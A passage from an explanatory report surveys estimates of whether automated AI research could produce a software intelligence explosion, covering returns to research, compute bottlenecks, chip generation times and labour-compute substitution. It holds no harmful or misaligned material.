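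Software progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider that roughly similar to the pace of 2025, when growing compute also contributed. So even if r were too low for an explosion, progress might not visibly slow in the first year after the supply of chips was frozen.

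The formula assumes that twice as many researchers working in parallel make progress twice as fast, which is generous because in practice they duplicate work and wait for one another. Davidson and Houlden therefore use 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when parallel labour doubles. Their median value for p is 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 23%. With r at 1.2, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 89%.

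### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast human research and software efficiency grow. If a field's cumulative research doubles every 12 months and its efficiency doubles every 9, r is about 1.3. Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from the research summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

| Field | Central estimate of r | Relevance to today's AI |
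|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Compute needed to train neural networks |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Data needed for training, not compute |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | Mostly no neural networks |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Mostly no neural networks |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | No neural networks in the programs studied |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Very rough |

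Image recognition is the best match, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research input there by counting people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. That count treats them all as equally productive and leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. The last row, which is weaker still, divides a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

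The data mostly omit improvements made after pretraining and gains in capability, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of r. Including each one might double r, which takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would be fixed. That range includes values above and below 1, so it leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

Newer work has not narrowed the range much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's (2025) central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last and that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

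That speed depends heavily on how well researchers work in parallel. The averages imply that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of any large organisation. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's median p, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years and require a trillionfold improvement in software.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates separate returns for efficiency (research output per unit of compute) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do). Tadepalli objects that combining them into a single measure of research effort implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Both returns have to exceed 1, because efficiency gains alone leave human researchers as the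 bottleneck, and capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, and published measurements of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

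*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. On these rough figures, software gains were not yet sufficient in September 2026, when people still did much of the research.

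### A simulation with compute held constant

Davidson and Houlden simulated how fast progress might become after full automation. They define this as the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, including the compute for experiments. Each run of the simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

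| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to software limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. For the same amounts of progress in less than four months, the probabilities are about 40% and 10%. These years of progress include gains from compute, which they estimate account for half of recent progress. Software alone would therefore have to make six years of progress at its usual rate to match three years of overall progress.

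The 60% figure is weaker evidence about r than it seems. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up would shorten this to 11 days. If the pace then held steady, with r at exactly 1, software would double 32 times in a year. That is eight years of software progress at the recent rate, or four years of overall AI progress. Fitting three years of overall progress into one requires only a steady sixfold speed-up, and under the range they chose, the probability of a speed-up at least that large is 60%.

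The initial jump is therefore at least as important as the feedback that follows it, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, and a simple economic model that gives a 15-times speed-up for software. Both depend on what extra researchers can achieve without extra compute for their experiments. Davidson and Houlden describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously.

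Compressing ten years into one would take an average twentyfold speed-up. By their account, this is plausible only if software can improve by more than ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and returns stay high until software nears its limits.

### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate those limits by comparing AI training with human learning, which takes roughly 10^24 FLOP (about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years). An AI trained with 10^28 FLOP would have used 10,000 times as much, so matching the brain's efficiency would be an improvement of four orders of magnitude. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the improvement could be between two and six orders of magnitude.

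They then argue that the brain is far from the limit. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter, but a brain has perhaps 10^14 connections and takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, a model could match one with between 10 and 100,000 times less training compute. Better teaching material might cut compute by another factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100. Several smaller items bring these savings to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 in case they have counted some gains twice, which gives a total of 6 to 16.

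Other estimates use similar reasoning. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, start from a training run of 10^29 FLOP and estimate 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for a 100,000-fold gain, or five orders of magnitude, but warns that returns could fade before software gets that far.

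The brain learns with relatively little computation, which is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. Estimates of gains beyond the brain's efficiency mostly come from multiplying guesses together. For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold, or just under three orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026.

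Even if the limit is distant, progress may also stop accelerating early. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1, the point where acceleration ends, after software has covered a sixth of the distance. With 11 orders of magnitude available, that happens after fewer than two, a gain of about 70-fold. Software would keep improving for a long time after that, but at a declining pace.

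### Whether r would hold with compute frozen

Every historical estimate of r comes from a period when compute was growing quickly. If the added compute caused much of the software progress, these estimates overstate how much researchers contributed, and r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

More compute could have helped in two ways. It let researchers run more and larger experiments, and it let them train successively larger models, where they could find easy improvements that nobody had been able to look for before. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that fixed hardware would remove the second source of progress, and Chan and colleagues agree that the historical data probably overstate r for this reason.

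Ho and Whitfill show how much the result depends on dividing credit for algorithmic progress between researchers and compute. They use growth rates equivalent to a company's algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year while its research staff grows 2.3-fold and its compute 3.7-fold. If the staff gets all the credit, the returns to labour, r, are about 1.3. If compute deserves two thirds of it, r falls by a factor of about three, to roughly 0.4. With the same growth rates, progress accelerates in the first case and fades in the second.

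Davidson and Houlden do allow for frozen compute in their estimate of r, which they reach through a chain of adjustments:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Add gains in capability | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Remove growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove access to new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

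The two hardware steps together cut r by more than half. They would lower the image recognition figure of 1.4 to about 0.6 if applied to it directly. The final estimate stays above 1 only because of the two upward adjustments, which are based on small experiments, studies of human productivity, and judgement.

Of the two steps, only the one for hardware scale is based on measurements. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to new hardware scales and multiply r by 9/16. But the two studies covered different years and used different methods, so some of the difference may have other causes.

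Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. If that rate replaced the threefold growth in Ho and Whitfill's example, r would be below 0.6 even if all the progress were attributed to staff. The 1.6 figure is only a rough guide because it comes from small models, but it is closer to the case of fixed hardware than the usual estimates are.

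Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year. If a laptop could train a model of GPT-3's size, every researcher could experiment at that scale. They add that researchers can extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also argue that millions of AI systems working as researchers could find errors before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

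The first reply works only if useful experiments stay the same size. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that if developers need to test ideas on much larger models as AI improves, more efficient algorithms may not increase the number of useful experiments.

Davidson and Houlden add a better argument about the number of experiments. They suggest that the most informative experiments use nearly as much compute as training a leading model. If a laboratory's compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Researchers made their past progress without an increase in the experiments that mattered most, so freezing compute might slow them less than it seems. They would still lose the easy improvements that each new scale provided.

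Even if r stays above 1, an explosion may not follow. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion also depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. Eth and Davidson expect the months spent training each new model to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

The historical data cannot show whether researchers or chips drove the progress, because both grew throughout the period. Separating their effects requires cases where one grew without the other, such as a laboratory that kept hiring while its compute stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill propose creating such cases by assigning compute budgets to research teams at random. Companies could also help by publishing how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI researchers. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,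 no public data exist on spending to run AI researchers.

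## The view that hardware sets the pace without being a gate

A third view holds that AI self-improvement can run on any recent generation of chips, but no faster than its slowest necessary step, which usually involves hardware. For example, training a new model takes months, however quickly AI researchers come up with the ideas behind it.

Suppose one cycle of self-improvement takes six months, with two spent developing ideas and writing code, one on experiments and three on training. If AI develops the ideas and writes the code 100 times as fast, the cycle still takes just over four months. Doing that work a million times as fast would save less than another day. To go much faster, the laboratory has to shorten the experiments and the training run, and that requires more compute, better chips or algorithms that need less calculation.

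### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide self-improvement into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, so that existing factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

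The table gives their rough estimates for each loop after AI has fully automated it. The estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room to improve before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new leading model: about 3 months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and producing a stock of chips: many months | 65% | About a millionfold |
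| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops, hardware research and chip production, are more likely to keep accelerating. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, compared with an estimated 1.2 doublings for software. Doubling research labour alone would have produced fewer than five. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which keeps the growth rate steady, and any improvement in the robots raises it.

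Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore think a weak software loop would not rule out an intelligence explosion. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% if AI automates both software and chip technology, and at 90% if it also automates production. In one scenario they find plausible, acceleration requires all three loops together. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.

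They expect AI to automate software first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data themselves. Much knowledge about chips, however, passes from master to apprentice outside those companies, and engineers have to test new hardware in the physical world.

### How long one turn takes now

The shortest turns take hours. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (September 2026) interviewed John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work at AI companies. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, O'Neill said that the coding company Cursor tests its Composer model every five hours and releases the new version only if it has improved.

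Such quick updates can't replace full training runs. O'Neill said some training methods make a model lose earlier abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning does less damage but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers go back and train a new one. The three expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months now to a week, a day and even an hour, but that would require solving this problem of continual learning.

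Chip design takes longer, though AI has begun to speed it up. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models. They took it from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models. That is half the typical development time, according to *This is how AI should be used* (Roach, 2026). These figures do not show how much of the saving came from AI, because Jalapeño has a narrower purpose than a general-purpose GPU and may have been quicker to design for that reason.

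OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November 2026, saying the models had improved circuits in Jalapeño's compute blocks, which do the arithmetic. It was applying the same approach to AMD chips and had also used its models to improve processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard.

This progress is in the part of the chip technology loop with the shortest delay, because it requires no change to the factories. A manufacturer still has to produce the chips in quantity, and data centres have to install them. If those steps take nine months, even instant design would only halve an 18-month cycle. Jalapeño also runs models but doesn't train them, so it could let a laboratory run more AI researchers but wouldn't shorten the training of their successors.

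Deeper changes to hardware take much longer. Ord says it would take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips.

### When growth reaches a vertical asymptote

Ord calls the time needed for one turn of a loop its generation time. In his August 2026 paper for Forethought, he shows that generation time largely determines how explosive self-improvement can be.

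Many models treat an AI's capability A as growing continuously, at a rate dA/dt = kA^m. If m is 1, growth is exponential. If m is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that the apparent gap between these two cases is partly a result of the formula. If A instead grows at a rate of A log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

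Real loops also move in steps, because a new model brings no benefit until it is ready. Let T₁ be the length of the first turn, T₂ the length of the second, and so on. Ord proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many turns fit into a limited time.
- The gains from the turns add up without limit.

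Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability is still finite at every date, even if each generation multiplies it by an enormous factor. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, the total is one year, and capability would become infinite by the end of that year even if each generation added only a single point.

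For example, suppose each turn doubles the efficiency of AI software. The first turn takes six months, and each later one takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, which is the ratio when returns to software research are 1.2. The total time is 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite.

Now suppose no turn can take less than three months. The first six turns take about 27 months and make the software 64 times as efficient. Every later turn takes three months, so growth becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. At month 55, the software is about 33,000 times as efficient as at the start.

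Growth is exponential here because every turn brings the same proportional gain. If successive three-month turns instead brought gains of 2, 4, 16 and 256 times, efficiency would rise 33,000-fold in one year. If that pattern continued, efficiency would grow faster than any exponential but wouldn't become infinite in a finite time.

A minimum generation time thus limits how many steps AI progress can take in a year, but not the size of each step. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts that automated research will compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. If training runs took three months, that year would fit four steps, and each would have to cover a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

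Ord thinks a constant proportional gain per turn is quite plausible. Progress would then speed up while AI replaced slow human work, continue for a while at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off near some limit. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would produce a decade of progress each year.

Ord's result also makes an explosion hard to recognise from a few years of data. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole endless series of turns, so accelerating progress over a few turns cannot show whether it will. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

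### Waiting for a training run or for new chips

In one of the earliest models of this kind, as Ord recounts, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed in 1985 that AI took over the work of making computer hardware faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that half a year. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years. But that would require manufacturers to introduce new generations of chips within days, and eventually within seconds, of one another.

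If each turn must wait for new chips, and a chip generation takes 18 months from the start of design to a working stock, only three turns fit into the 55 months of the earlier example. If each turn doubles efficiency, the total gain is eightfold, compared with 33,000-fold when the limit is a three-month training run. To keep up with training runs that each double efficiency, every chip generation would have to bring a 64-fold gain. Epoch AI estimates that the step from H100-class chips to GB200 systems less than doubled performance per dollar.

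Chipmakers can release new chips more often by developing several generations at once, but this doesn't shorten the time it takes for better AI to lead to better hardware. Engineers have to finalize a chip's design long before the chip goes into service, so the design can benefit only from the AI available while they were working on it.

Better algorithms can shorten training runs, although they don't shorten the time that chips spend in a factory. A laboratory that makes its algorithms three times as efficient can train the same model in one month instead of three. But it then gives up the better model it could have trained in the full three months, so it has to divide its efficiency gains between speed and capability. Eth and Davidson considered an AI that repeatedly shortens its own training in this way, but they do not expect such improvements to continue forever.

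If training sets the minimum, progress can therefore still be very fast, and the laboratory can partly control its speed. If chips set the minimum, progress is much slower, and its speed depends on suppliers that the laboratory doesn't own.

### Lambert and Naam on the limits of more compute

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but thinks that friction will offset much of the benefit. He argues that a laboratory gets more loss and repetition as it puts more compute and agents into a problem.

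Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about work that only partly divides among parallel workers. If 90% of a research project divides perfectly and the other 10% does not divide, a hundred agents complete it 9.2 times as fast as one agent. Ten thousand agents complete it just under ten times as fast, which is the limit for any number of agents. Copies of one model also tend to suggest similar ideas. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

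If that is right, chips that run more agents will soon add little, while chips that finish an experiment sooner will remain valuable. Lambert also points out that people decide who gets compute. He describes the early improvements as local optimisations that use less than $1 million of resources a day, and doubts that companies would give AI models billions of dollars of compute to run experiments without human involvement.

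The human part of this bottleneck may be temporary. By August 2026, five months after Lambert wrote, AI was doing far more of Anthropic's research with little supervision. The time experiments take is a more durable obstacle, because an AI that takes over a researcher's decisions still has to wait for results.

Naam argues that keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, AI research would slow down whenever the supply of inputs such as compute stopped growing fast enough.

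Other estimates of the shortfall are smaller. The figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply a loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Two of its authors work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and they describe their numbers as a very loose first draft. In a July note for METR (2026), they write that a shortage of data, training compute, experiments, or compute for running models could make an acceleration fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and Naam's estimate of the shortfall depends heavily on this.

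### Several software turns within one chip generation

Defenders of the software view can accept that chips arrive slowly. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that even if AI automated chip research and software research at the same time, the software loop could drive the vast majority of progress because its cycles are shorter. Six three-month training runs fit into an 18-month chip generation. If each run doubled the software's efficiency, the software would be 64 times as efficient when the new chips arrived.

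That calculation assumes the gains do not shrink. Suppose instead that the first training run brings one doubling, the next half a doubling, the next a quarter, and so on. Six runs would then bring just under two doublings, or almost a fourfold gain, and further runs on the same chips would add almost nothing. The laboratory would make a burst of progress after each new generation of chips and then wait for the next. Software would drive progress within each generation, but the pace over a decade would depend on how often new chips arrived.

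Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a related possibility, in which a rapid software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain and the two hardware loops later drive further progress at a slower pace. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of the software loop cannot show this second phase because it holds compute constant.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published in November 2026, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about how far software could go by itself. Erdil defined a "software-only singularity" as a large software intelligence explosion in which compute and real-world data both stay roughly fixed. It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be confident in this and gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while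 Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

They also disagree about when the loop could begin. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is earlier than the date given in 2025, when the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu as expecting 2045 or later and considering an intelligence explosion implausible.

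Erdil's estimate is close to that of the software view's defenders. Davidson and Houlden's figures for a similar speed-up also range from about 10% to 20%, but they assume that AI has already automated the research, while Erdil's estimate also has to allow for the chance that it won't within three years. If software alone falls short, as Erdil expects, further acceleration would depend on more data and compute, and therefore on how fast companies can design chips and build factories.

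## Whether more research effort can replace compute

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what would happen if a laboratory gained millions of AI researchers but no more chips. The researchers might get more out of every experiment, or find improvements that need no experiments, and progress could then keep speeding up. But if testing every idea takes a lot of compute, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

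### A formula with a ceiling

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a constant-elasticity production function, which they usually apply to workers and machines. For AI research it is:

output = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Output is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (human or AI), and C is compute. The weight a sets how much labour matters at the start, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. L and C both start at 1, so output does too. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

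Suppose C stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so the laboratory can never make progress more than 32 times as fast as today by adding researchers alone.

The table gives the pace of progress, relative to today's, for a = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| ρ | Elasticity | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
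|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Towards −∞ | Towards 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Epoch AI, quoted in Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Economists had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that, if AI research were similar, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

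Factory data are a poor guide to these ceilings. Doubling labour raises output by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0. That difference would be hard to measure, yet adding labour alone can never more than double output if ρ is −1, while it can raise output without limit if ρ is 0. Davidson notes that the economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

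Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu combine this effect with the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates as long as the returns to software research, r, are above 1. If it is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so r must be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weight and above 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight. If it is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

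These are conditions for unlimited growth. A laboratory that reached a ceiling of 32 would not meet them, but it would still have made several years of progress in a few months.

### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu used prices to make the first estimate of the elasticity for AI laboratories. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory buys more of it per researcher, and the elasticity determines how much more. If the relative price halves, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 buys four times as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 buys only 1.4 times as much.

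Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. They measured labour as total headcount because the data do not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the GPUs each laboratory was probably using, divided by the FLOP they deliver. For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for the models each laboratory released in a year.

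They fitted two versions of the formula. The baseline uses research compute as the second input. The other version uses the number of experiments the laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The table shows the estimated elasticities.

| Data used | Baseline | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
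| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

At the baseline elasticity of 2.58, labour replaces compute so well that a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 330 times as fast. The frontier estimate is −0.10, which is not a possible elasticity but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments. The frontier result is similar in every check, but the baseline falls just below 1 when Whitfill and Wu change how they calculate compute prices. They nevertheless describe both results as similar throughout.

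A hypothetical example shows how one modelling choice can reverse the answer. Suppose that over some years the price of a FLOP falls tenfold, the largest training run and research compute each grow a thousandfold, and staff grows tenfold at constant wages. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so the elasticity is 2. But a frontier experiment now takes a thousand times as many FLOP at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times as much. The laboratory can run as many of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per researcher. The number per researcher has therefore fallen tenfold in response to a hundredfold rise in price, so the elasticity is 0.5. Both calculations use the same spending and differ only in whether they treat the laboratory as buying FLOP or frontier experiments.

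Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each version. If the baseline version were right, taking training compute into account should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. For the frontier version, they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant.

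This assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation. Once training compute cancels out, the frontier estimate depends only on whether laboratories with a given amount of it employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. They did not, but laboratories that were hiring as fast as they could might have behaved this way even if compute were a good substitute for staff.

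The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, rather than a third as much. An error by the same factor every year would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

The frontier result is also hard to reconcile with the fairly steady improvement in algorithms. If labour cannot replace frontier experiments, and the number of these experiments has not grown since 2014, then effective research effort has also not grown. Either ideas were not getting harder to find, laboratories were running more frontier experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed, or each larger scale of training made new improvements available.

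### Davidson's case for weaker bottlenecks

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, higher than most economic estimates, partly because those estimates describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. That already exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 for a ρ of −0.4. If the guess is even roughly right, Epoch AI's figure is too low for AI research, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

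Another reason is that bottlenecks weaken as people reorganise their work. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers, they get in each other's way, but over the years its managers find better ways to use them, so long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. But they would still have to learn which ways of working get good results from few experiments, and learning that might itself take experiments.

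Davidson adds that unlimited AI researchers could in principle replace an experiment entirely by doing a neural network's calculations in their heads, but accepts that this is not feasible in practice. On a fixed stock of chips, it would make the compute shortage worse, because the AI researchers also run on chips and would need far more compute to simulate an experiment in their heads than to run it.

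Davidson's most important argument, which Eth and Davidson also make, is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so neither input is really fixed. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version removes this benefit. A laboratory that uses better algorithms to train a more capable model must also run its frontier experiments on more capable models, and the two effects cancel out.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can extrapolate reliably from a thousandth of the frontier scale get a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this one-time gain does not change the conditions for an explosion. For software to accelerate indefinitely on fixed chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones.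 Chan and colleagues similarly conclude from these estimates that a software explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow.

Davidson also points out that the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress did not slow. A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* replied that the number of such experiments inside each laboratory may not have fallen. A company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still spend half of that on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run. Davidson has the impression that laboratories' training runs have grown faster than their supply of compute, but is not confident of this.

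Finally, Davidson argues that only one of the routes to saving compute, such as smaller experiments or better tools, has to succeed. This is persuasive if a single route can save enough compute by itself. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how one part of AI development can stall gains in another, much as Amdahl's law limits the speedup from parallel work. Some routes can also save only a limited amount. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its top speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

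Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. If software efficiency normally triples each year, it would have to improve about ten times as fast. At a ρ of −0.2, that pace would require roughly a thousand times as much research labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

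Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks are unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because progress is initially similar in speed for values of ρ between −0.2 and 0. In the table, however, a thousandfold increase in labour already makes progress three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

Davidson bases the low end of his range for ρ mainly on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and a ceiling below 30 is somewhat implausible. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

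### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

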